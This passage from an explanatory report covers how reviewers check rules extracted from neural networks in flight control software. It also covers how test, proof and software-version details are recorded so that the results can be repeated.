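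| 3 | 0.785 to 0.818 | 19,206 to 19,999 | 1.25 to 1.83 | 0.274 to 0.405 |

A reviewer can question these rules without knowing anything about neural networks. Speed rises from one rule to the next while altitude falls, so the examples behind them probably came from an aircraft that was speeding up as it descended. None of the three rules covers Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet, but the network would still give an answer there, based on nodes placed for other conditions. The coefficient's ranges meet or nearly meet from one rule to the next, which fits a requirement for smooth transitions. Two other outputs, not in the table, are exactly 0 in all three rules, and the reviewer should ask whether they were also 0 in the training data.

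Darrah and colleagues suggest comparing the input ranges in the rules with those in the specification. For example, if the software creates its first two nodes with all values at zero, the rules may extend beyond the flight envelope. Speed and altitude should never be zero in flight, so any rule that includes zero for either needs a closer look.

How far the rules can be trusted depends on how closely they match the network. On the iris flowers, they disagreed with it nearly a fifth of the time, and Darrah and colleagues had not yet settled how to measure their accuracy on flight data. A later version of the method, based on the exact shape of each node's region, matched a snapshot of the network completely. With the simpler rules, a violation can be confirmed only by running the network on that input.

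The reviewer then has to record all this so that someone else can repeat it. Zhang and Li (2019) reviewed 83 studies in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* and found that little of the work had gone into repeatability and that none of the studies focused on defining the test configuration precisely. The record of a picture should identify the network file, plotting software, data, grid, scales, viewpoint and fixed inputs. The record of a test should include the exact inputs and outputs. The record of a proof should include the property as the tool received it, the tool's version and the time limit, and should list any check that ran out of time as unanswered, not passed.

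The software version can affect the verdict. Ladner and colleagues rerun every counterexample with one fixed version of the program that runs the networks, because an output very close to a limit may cross it in one version but not in another.
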